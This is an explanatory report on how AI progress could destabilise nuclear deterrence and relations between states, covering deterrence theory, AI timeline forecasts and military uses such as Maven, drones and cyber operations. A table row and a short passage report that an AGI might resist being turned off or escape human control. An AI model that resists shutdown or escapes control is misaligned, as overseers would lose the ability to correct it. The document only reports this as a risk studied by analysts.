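# How Advanced AI Could Destabilise Relations Between States, Whenever It Arrives

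## The concern and the ideas behind it

Some security analysts fear that large and rapid gains in artificial intelligence (AI) could upset the balance of power between states, weaken the threat of nuclear retaliation that has helped to keep the great powers from fighting one another, and push governments into choices that end in a catastrophic war. Many of them have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though less capable systems could start the same trouble. The argument has four links:

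1. AI capability rises.
2. The distribution of power between states shifts, or leaders believe that it has shifted or soon will.
3. States respond by arming, by racing to build better AI, by sabotaging a rival's AI projects or by striking with military force.
4. One of these responses ends in a catastrophic war.

The number of deaths that makes a war catastrophic is a matter of convention. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) set the threshold at one million deaths across several parts of the world within a few years at most. They grant that any such threshold is open to dispute, but theirs excludes most wars between states.

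*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses a thought experiment to show how this instability might begin. It supposes that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and it relies on them because they are so hard to find. On these assumptions, before the last of the twelve first deploys, the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A government that saw this coming would have reason to build other missiles, speed up its own AI work or interfere with its rival's. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that faster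 research yields better detection, but the sea might stay opaque however quickly the science advances.

The whole chain is less likely to occur than any single link in it. If each of the last three links had an even chance of following from the one before, a rise in capability would lead to catastrophe one time in eight. Nobody has measured the real odds, and this calculation covers only one crisis, while rivals who go through several run the risk each time. The second link can also occur without a real breakthrough, because leaders act on what they think a rival can do, and a mistaken belief can set off the same responses.

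### Deterrence, stability and the motives for war

The terms for the middle of the chain come mostly from the Cold War. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing potential attackers that they would fail or lose more than they gained. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other, in good part because each expected the other to retaliate with gas.

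Deterrence between nuclear powers rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States gained an especially secure form of it in November 1960, when the submarine USS George Washington left on patrol with sixteen nuclear missiles that Soviet forces had little hope of finding. The danger is therefore a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them.

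A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first. Europe lacked it in July 1914. Germany's war plan called for beating France before Russia could finish mobilising, so every day of Russian mobilisation reduced Germany's chance of doing so, and the diplomats ran out of time. Arms-race stability, which concerns years rather than days, exists when neither side feels pressed to build up its forces quickly. Britain felt this pressure strongly in 1909, when the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its battleship programme. The British cabinet was divided between ordering four new battleships and ordering six, but eventually ordered eight. The German ships then came more slowly than the Admiralty had predicted. A state can have crisis stability without arms-race stability. For much of the Cold War, the superpowers had little to gain from striking first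 but still kept trying to outbuild each other.

Often neither side in such a race wants a war. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. When the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s, American planners worried that their missiles would no longer get through. Partly for that reason, they put several warheads on each missile, which made Soviet missile silos easier to destroy. AI could make this dilemma worse, because an outsider can hardly tell a cautious programme from a threatening one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They write that AI's civilian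 and military uses are deeply integrated and often work identically, so checking on a rival would mean prying into its military and economic secrets.

Two motives for attacking first are easy to confuse. A state starts a pre-emptive war because an attack on it seems imminent. Israel gave this reason for destroying Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A state starts a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely on the argument that Saddam Hussein would otherwise grow more dangerous with weapons of mass destruction, which Iraq turned out not to have. The US government called its policy pre-emption, but it was prevention by the usual definitions.

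A strike on a rival's AI programme would usually be preventive, because the attacker would be acting on a forecast of the rival's strength. In a confrontation, the strike could also be pre-emptive. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state which believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

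### Two neighbouring dangers, and a list of five

Much of the debate about AI and catastrophe concerns two pathways other than war between states. In one, AI escapes human control and acts against the intentions of the people who built it. In the other, terrorists use AI to make weapons that were once beyond their skill. War between states could occur without either, even if every AI system involved does what its owners want and public officials give all the critical orders. Pruet and colleagues make a similar distinction. They observe that AI companies concentrate on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), safety and broad access, while public discussion of national security focuses on cyber operations, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons. They treat relations between nations as a separate domain.

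Loss of control and conflict between states also call for different remedies. Reliable control over AI would remove the danger of escape, but it might intensify rivalry between states, since a system that follows instructions is more useful for exercising national power. Still, each danger can contribute to the other. Brundage argues that fierce competition drives companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, which makes accidents and loss of control more likely. A government might also attack a rival's AI project because it expects the rival to lose control of it.

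Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed all of these dangers together in a February 2025 paper on the hard problems that AGI poses for national security. Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee a month later, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). Three of the five problems are part of the concern about war between states.

| Problem | What could happen | Part of the interstate concern? |
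|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly gives one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that completely disables the other side's means of cyber retaliation | Yes, as a sudden shift in power |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes states strong, and those that adopt it best gain influence | Yes, as a broader shift in power |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI guides untrained people through the steps of developing dangerous weapons | No, this is the terrorism pathway |
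| Artificial entities | AGI acts as an independent agent and may resist attempts to turn it off | No, this is the loss-of-control pathway |
| Instability | The pursuit of AGI raises tensions and leads to arms build-ups or early strikes | Yes, as the response of states |

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts could both change the distribution of power. A wonder weapon might bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Systemic shifts have more historical precedent. Drawing on studies of past military innovations, Mitre argues that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. Under the heading of instability, he describes the remaining steps towards war and says that what nations believe about the feasibility of AGI, and about the advantage of getting it first, "could become as critical as the technology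 itself". His testimony is a short list of possible events with no probabilities, and it supports the step from rivalry to war only with an analogy to the nuclear arms race.

The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Such a strike would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other means of delivery. A state with a huge economic and conventional military lead would therefore still not dare to invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon's main worry is that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction, and the means of mass subversion, into the hands of individuals and small groups.

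Fearon's argument applies to real shifts in power and much less to imagined ones. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect, so a state could still attack because it fears a first strike that is actually impossible. Fearon's argument can therefore reassure a government only if that government and its rival both find it convincing.

### Where the idea came from

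Military interest in AI is nearly as old as the field. Maas and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, RAND forecast long-range trends in automation, and planners discussed using AI in nuclear command and control. This is the system of people, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and to order and carry out the release of its own weapons. In the 1980s the United States put $1 billion into the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year effort to achieve full machine intelligence that fell well short of its goal. The study of global catastrophe also grew out of alarm about nuclear weapons, but when its researchers turned to AI, they mostly pictured a future system slipping out of control. Maas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that few had examined how military uses of AI might cause a catastrophe.

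Maas and colleagues thought lethal autonomous weapons, the "killer robots" of public debate, were unlikely to kill on a global scale in the near term, given their cost and how many anyone could produce. They considered AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons considerably more dangerous, and sketched six hypothetical scenarios in which it could make nuclear escalation more likely. They largely left AGI aside.

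A second group of writers started from AGI. RAND opened a research programme on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that the programme aims to have governments ready for AGI "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives". Others tied the argument to fast progress. The essays *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* examined how even a small early lead in AI could give one nation a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI.

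The present concern combines nuclear strategy, which can draw on decades of crises, with expectations about AI based on very few cases. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders for their paper, and none felt confident predicting how AI would change international security.

### The setting in late 2026

The United States and China lead the competition in AI. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to build AI into conventional systems and nuclear command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia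 had offered to keep observing the central limits informally, and Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States did not respond before the treaty expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns of worst-case planning and less transparency if the two sides reach no new agreement. Both would make mistaken beliefs about a rival more likely. China has never accepted a limit on its strategic arsenal. The US Defense Department, in figures cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, puts the Chinese stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times its size in 2020, and expects 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles worldwide held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before. France plans a larger arsenal, and the United States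 plans a larger missile defence. Perry World House concludes that nuclear-armed countries are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

Diplomacy has done little to counter this. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable and no plan for arms control talks. The three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with France and Britain since 2010, and Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) finds that it has produced no tangible results on arms control. In May the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of the world to forgo nuclear weapons and the recognised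 nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The immediate dispute was over Iran. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament. The text had already lost much of its substance before the conference ended. The first draft mentioned a successor to New START and the need to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, but United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) notes that the last draft contained neither.

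## What it means for the concern not to depend on a date

Arguments about AI and war often begin with "timelines", a word with several meanings. Someone who says that timelines are short may mean that AGI will arrive soon, that AI is already very capable, that it is improving quickly, or that one country is about to pull away from the rest. A rival government would respond differently to each of these. To tell whether a claim is date-independent, meaning that its support does not rest on AI reaching some level by a particular year, it helps to keep five things apart:

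- The date of arrival is the year in which AI reaches a stated level, such as AGI.
- Level is how capable the best AI is at a given moment.
- Pace is how fast the level rises.
- Lead is how far one state is ahead of another, in months or as a multiple of capability.
- Belief is what leaders think about level, pace and lead, rightly or wrongly.

The early history of nuclear weapons shows that the size of a state's lead, the level of capability, and beliefs about who is ahead can change separately. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did (1945 and 1949) and a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years before it (1952 and 1955). The American lead shrank, but the level of capability rose steeply, as the 1952 hydrogen device was several hundred times as powerful as the 1945 bomb. Many of the scientists who built the American bomb feared that Germany was ahead, although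 the German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

### Moving the date, then changing the pace

Suppose two hostile states are developing AI at the same pace, with one six months ahead. If the leader reaches AGI in January 2030, its rival, which will get there in July, must decide whether to wait, hurry, sabotage or strike. If the leader instead reaches AGI in January 2045, the rival is at the same relative disadvantage and faces the same decision. The rival may feel safer if it has used the extra fifteen years well, by hiding its missiles, building its own chip factories or negotiating, but the later date alone gives it no reason for calm.

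The pace of progress can also change while the date stays at 2030. If capability doubles every D months, a state that is L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times its rival's capability. A six-month lead therefore makes a state about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every 12 months, and about 3.2 times as capable if it doubles every 3.6 months. The rival is six months behind in both cases, but the larger capability gap in the second gives it more reason to act before it has checked its facts.

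The 3.6-month doubling time comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It refers to a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, time horizons grow roughly tenfold each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the pace before 2024 at only about threefold a year. At that older pace, a six-month lead meant a time horizon about 1.7 times as long (the square root of three).

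| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Value of a six-month lead | Growth since a three-month-old intelligence report | Growth during two years of treaty talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 100 times |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 9 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 4 times |

A state can therefore fall further behind a rival even if its lag in months stays the same. If the pace quickened from the bottom row's rate to the top row's, the gap would grow from 1.4 times to 3.2 times.

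Date and pace are partly linked, because the date depends on how many doublings remain and how long each one takes. At 3.6 months per doubling, fifteen years hold fifty doublings, a roughly quadrillion-fold increase. The 2045 scenario therefore makes sense only if AGI lies enormously far beyond present systems, or if progress stalls for years and then resumes. People who expect AGI late usually expect slower progress on average, which makes any given lead smaller. Progress could still be fast in the last few years before AGI arrives.

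### What the factor of 3.2 measures

The calculation treats each doubling of task length as an equal step, which is only roughly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's figures from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. In this analysis, difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that benchmark scores may rank models correctly without showing how many times better one is than another.

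The pace of AI progress is easier to measure than the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the reanalysis did not test for one possible bias, that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks. With a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time, a six-month lead would mean a time horizon between about 2.9 and 3.6 times as long as the rival's. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is over four months of progress at the present pace. An error that affected both states' models equally would cancel out of the comparison, but a government that tests its own models and has to guess at a rival's secret ones cannot count on the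 errors being equal.

The more serious doubt is whether AI improves as quickly at real work as at tidy test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If AI improves at that slower pace at messy work such as planning a military operation, a six-month lead in such work may be worth a factor closer to 1.4 than 3.2. Even so, the same lead in months is a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. This does not establish how much military power the extra capability would bring.

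### How far the dates diverge

The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* depicted AI advancing within 2027 from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate the pair later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines that milestone as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their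 work.

The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now expect that AI will probably be able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the revision was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer.

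Other forecasts differ from this by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling by 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,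 2026), also gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

Differences in definition do not explain the gap, since Lifland and his co-authors have in mind AI better than the top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The panel's forecasts have been too slow so far. Its groups were asked how long a task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their medians were between 3 and 4 hours, and METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but only weak support for 2027. An argument about nuclear stability that relies on either year is open to dispute, because people who study the question closely disagree by more than two decades.

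A single forecaster can revise the expected date of advanced AI more than the expected pace of progress afterwards. After the same METR report, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit that acceleration. The acceleration may matter more to a rival state than the date, because it would turn a small lead into a large one.

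Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues also start from very different dates. Sarah Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage expects a version limited to computer-based work by the end of 2027. Their main dispute is over pace. Kreps fears a long, murky interim in which states misjudge each other, and argues that quick progress would be safer if rivals could observe it. The arrival date matters to her argument only because it affects how long that interim lasts. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, partly because rapid change makes international crises likely.

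### RAND's warning about 2040

In April 2018, RAND announced Geist and Lohn's paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* under the headline *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*. The paper contains both a mechanism by which AI could upend nuclear stability and a date by which this could happen, but the support for the two is very different.

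Better sensors and better analysis of their data could let an attacker find and destroy the submarines and mobile missiles that a state keeps for retaliation. States might pursue this ability only for bargaining power, but their opponents could not be sure that they would not attack. Geist and Lohn also described stabilising effects, since better intelligence could reduce misreadings of a rival's actions and AI might eventually make fewer errors than people.

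The paper uses the year 2040 because it was part of a RAND initiative called Security 2040, which set out to imagine the security problems of that year. The paper drew on workshops with experts. Its summary, which the website OODA Loop reproduces, says that the danger could arise by then "even with only modest rates of technical progress", and that it depends partly on how adversaries perceive AI. The warning therefore applies even if progress is slow, as long as sensing reaches a certain level or a state believes that a rival has reached it. Geist told Gizmodo that autonomous systems could undermine stability without killing anyone.

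A forecast that missile submarines will be easy to find by 2040 will have failed if they are still hard to find then, but the mechanism behind it could still operate in 2055. Because nobody can refute a mechanism without a date simply by waiting, it has to be tested in other ways, such as by checking whether detection is improving faster than concealment and whether navies are changing their patrols in response.

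### Arguments for reassurance can lack a date too

James Fearon's arguments that AGI would leave nuclear retaliation intact also "do not depend critically on how soon" AGI or superintelligence arrives, he writes in the same collection. The obstacles to a disarming strike that he describes would exist in any decade. He adds that shorter timelines could plausibly be more destabilising by creating greater risks of panicked responses and harmful applications, especially if unregulated access lets people invent malicious uses.

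The caveat about panic concerns belief and the time available to think, so a government surprised by a breakthrough could also panic in 2045. Parts of Fearon's argument also depend on pace. He says it would help, in the case of conventional missile forces, if the defender had time to build and adjust. Whether the defender would have enough time is also a question for nuclear forces, which take years to rebuild.

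### What the date does settle

A sceptic can reply that war or peace depends mostly on circumstances that the date helps to determine, such as which treaties are in force, where the world gets its chips and who governs. AGI in 2027 would arrive with no treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, and with Taiwan, which Brundage names as a possible flash point, still making most cutting-edge chips. It would also arrive under Donald Trump, whom Rendall and his co-authors quote as proclaiming, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By 2050, Americans will have held six more presidential elections, and chip factories may be spread across several continents.

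The objection is right that the date affects the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrival of AGI carries a 6% chance of a great war if no arms treaty is in force and a 2% chance if one is. If there is certain to be no treaty in 2030 and an even chance of one in 2045, the risk is 6% in 2030 and 4% in 2045, a third lower. But the reasoning that links a missing treaty to a higher risk is the same in both years, and someone with no idea when AGI will come could still conclude that a treaty would help. A later date would remove the concern only if the great powers were by then no longer rivals or no longer held nuclear weapons.

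The date also affects what to do first, since a submarine programme that takes twenty years can't help against a danger two years away. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) addresses this by asking leaders to prepare whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI, while warning that events could force decisions "this decade, if not during this presidential term". It treats an early date as a possibility to prepare for, which requires much less confidence than predicting one.

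We can therefore ask which of level, pace, lead and belief any claim about AI and war depends on. The undersea sensing example depends on pace, because detection has to improve faster than a navy can replace its submarines, and it would apply equally to a later class of submarine. Brundage's warning about a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail depends only on belief. By contrast, a prediction that AGI will cause a war before the next US president takes office in January 2029 depends on a date, and it would be wrong if AGI came in 2035.

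## How AI capability becomes military power

A lead in AI changes the balance of power only if a state can turn it into something that works in war. That takes four steps, and a state can stall at any of them. Suppose an AI model works out how a thousand drones could attack together without colliding or all choosing the same target.

1. From model to design: engineers have to find out whether the idea works. This takes minutes if a computer can check the answer, but flight tests take months.
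2. From design to production: factories need motors, batteries, chips and explosives, and a government has to find the money.
3. From production to adoption: soldiers have to train with the drones, and commanders have to decide who may order an attack and trust the system enough to change their plans.
4. From adoption to results in battle: the enemy may learn to jam the drones, or the drones may destroy every target without bringing the war closer to an end.

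Because the steps follow one another, speeding up only one has a limited effect. If a weapon takes two years to design, five to produce and three to adopt, a tenfold speed-up in design cuts the total only from 10 years to 8.2. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects the later steps to remain slow because they involve thousands of small decisions by people who have conflicting preferences and each know things the others don't. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

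### Targeting and intelligence

The American military's Maven Smart System is one of the best-documented military uses of AI. Palantir's software combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and proposes aircraft or missiles to hit them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a Pentagon official saying that people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the most admired targeting team of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

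Language models are a recent addition to the Pentagon's Maven system. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Anthropic's model Claude as an interface that helps operators use Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. Under Pentagon policy, people must still select every target, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The tenfold figure may be a better measure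 of staff work than of firepower, since every strike still requires an aircraft or a launcher, a crew and a munition.

The pace also fell after the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. This averages about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. The conversion failed at its fourth step, after the first three had worked. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor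 that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The war shows that AI lets a small staff direct a very large air campaign. But it is a poor guide to a conflict between major powers, because Iran could neither match American air power nor retaliate with nuclear weapons. China could attack the satellites, data links and air bases that a system like Maven depends on, and it could use AI in the same way itself. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles.

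### Drones and mass

AI can also make large numbers of cheap weapons more effective. In Ukraine, small explosive drones now cause around 80% of battlefield casualties, according to The Kyiv Independent. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, but that figure is for strikes, not all of which cause casualties.

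Most of this effect comes from low cost and large numbers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI greatly improves particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets and steering the last stretch of a flight. Ukrainian systems typically do not find, choose and attack targets entirely on their own, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

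Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a technical lead in drones for long. When jamming began to cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, Russia introduced drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Ukraine tried to follow the cables back to the pilots and then built fibre-optic drones of its own. According to Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war*, falling even a month behind is fatal, and most American drone makers have been far too slow and expensive for such a contest. Control over supporting services also matters. On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. The Institute for the Study of War found that this quickly weakened Russian strikes on distant supply lines, although Russia was already looking for substitutes.

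Drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger country, and Russian advances largely stalled in 2026. Drones can also help an attacker. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had held territory and retaken some. The war is better evidence of how fast enemies copy each other than of how the United States and China would fight. A war between those two would probably centre on Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the closest point, beyond the range of most small battlefield drones.

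### Cyber operations

Software needs no factory, so cyber operations can skip most of the production step. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, was using Anthropic's model Mythos for attacks, with about six of the company's engineers working inside the agency. A New York Times article from August, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, describes the use as experimental, with the NSA testing the American military's own defences and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A former official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". Neither article identifies a foreign network that the model has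 broken into, so they are better evidence of official demand than of results.

Adoption stalled here for political reasons. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by banning the company as a supply-chain risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). In July, the Air Force told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September, but within a month it told them they could wait. Yet a Pentagon official told the Times that the department had integrated one of Google's Gemini models within four days of its commercial release.

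The clearest sign of what AI could do in this field came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake cannot fix them. The companies promptly told the US government, withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

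A state that alone knew of such a weakness might be able to read a rival's messages until the rival changed its systems. It is unclear whether this one would allow that, because the companies did not name the algorithms or say how much an attack would cost. The discovery shows that AI can produce knowledge of military value without a weapons programme. It also suggests that such knowledge is hard to monopolise, since two companies reached it independently. The companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. How long any advantage lasted would then depend largely on how quickly the rival replaced its old cryptography.

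### Faster weapons research and industry

AI could also help to invent weapons. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes a kind of "scientific strip-mining". In its example, six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, take a year to produce one promising idea for breaking a code, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At that price, AI would be the better buy even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed.

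This reasoning applies only to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Thirteen months before the December statement, Generous and colleagues listed codebreaking among them, along with the design of explosive charges and new ways to identify undersea vehicles. A computer can check a proposed attack on a code, but a submarine detector must eventually be tested at sea. They also noted that AI found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year. Such a compound might lead to better tank armour or a coating that hides aircraft from radar, but somebody still has to make it in quantity and show that it withstands use.

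Weapons production remains slow. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Fearon therefore suggests that the most important military effect of AGI may be to let one state produce weapons far more efficiently than all the others. He expects this to depend more on the quality of government and society than on the AI itself, because somebody has to decide which factories close and who loses a contract.

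Nobody has a good measure of how much AI speeds up science as a whole. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that better predictions from wrong theories could slow science down. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but added that a country that had made one would try to keep it secret.

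### Whether attackers or defenders gain

More military power on both sides does not necessarily make conquest easier. The offence-defence balance describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the ratio between the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory and the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

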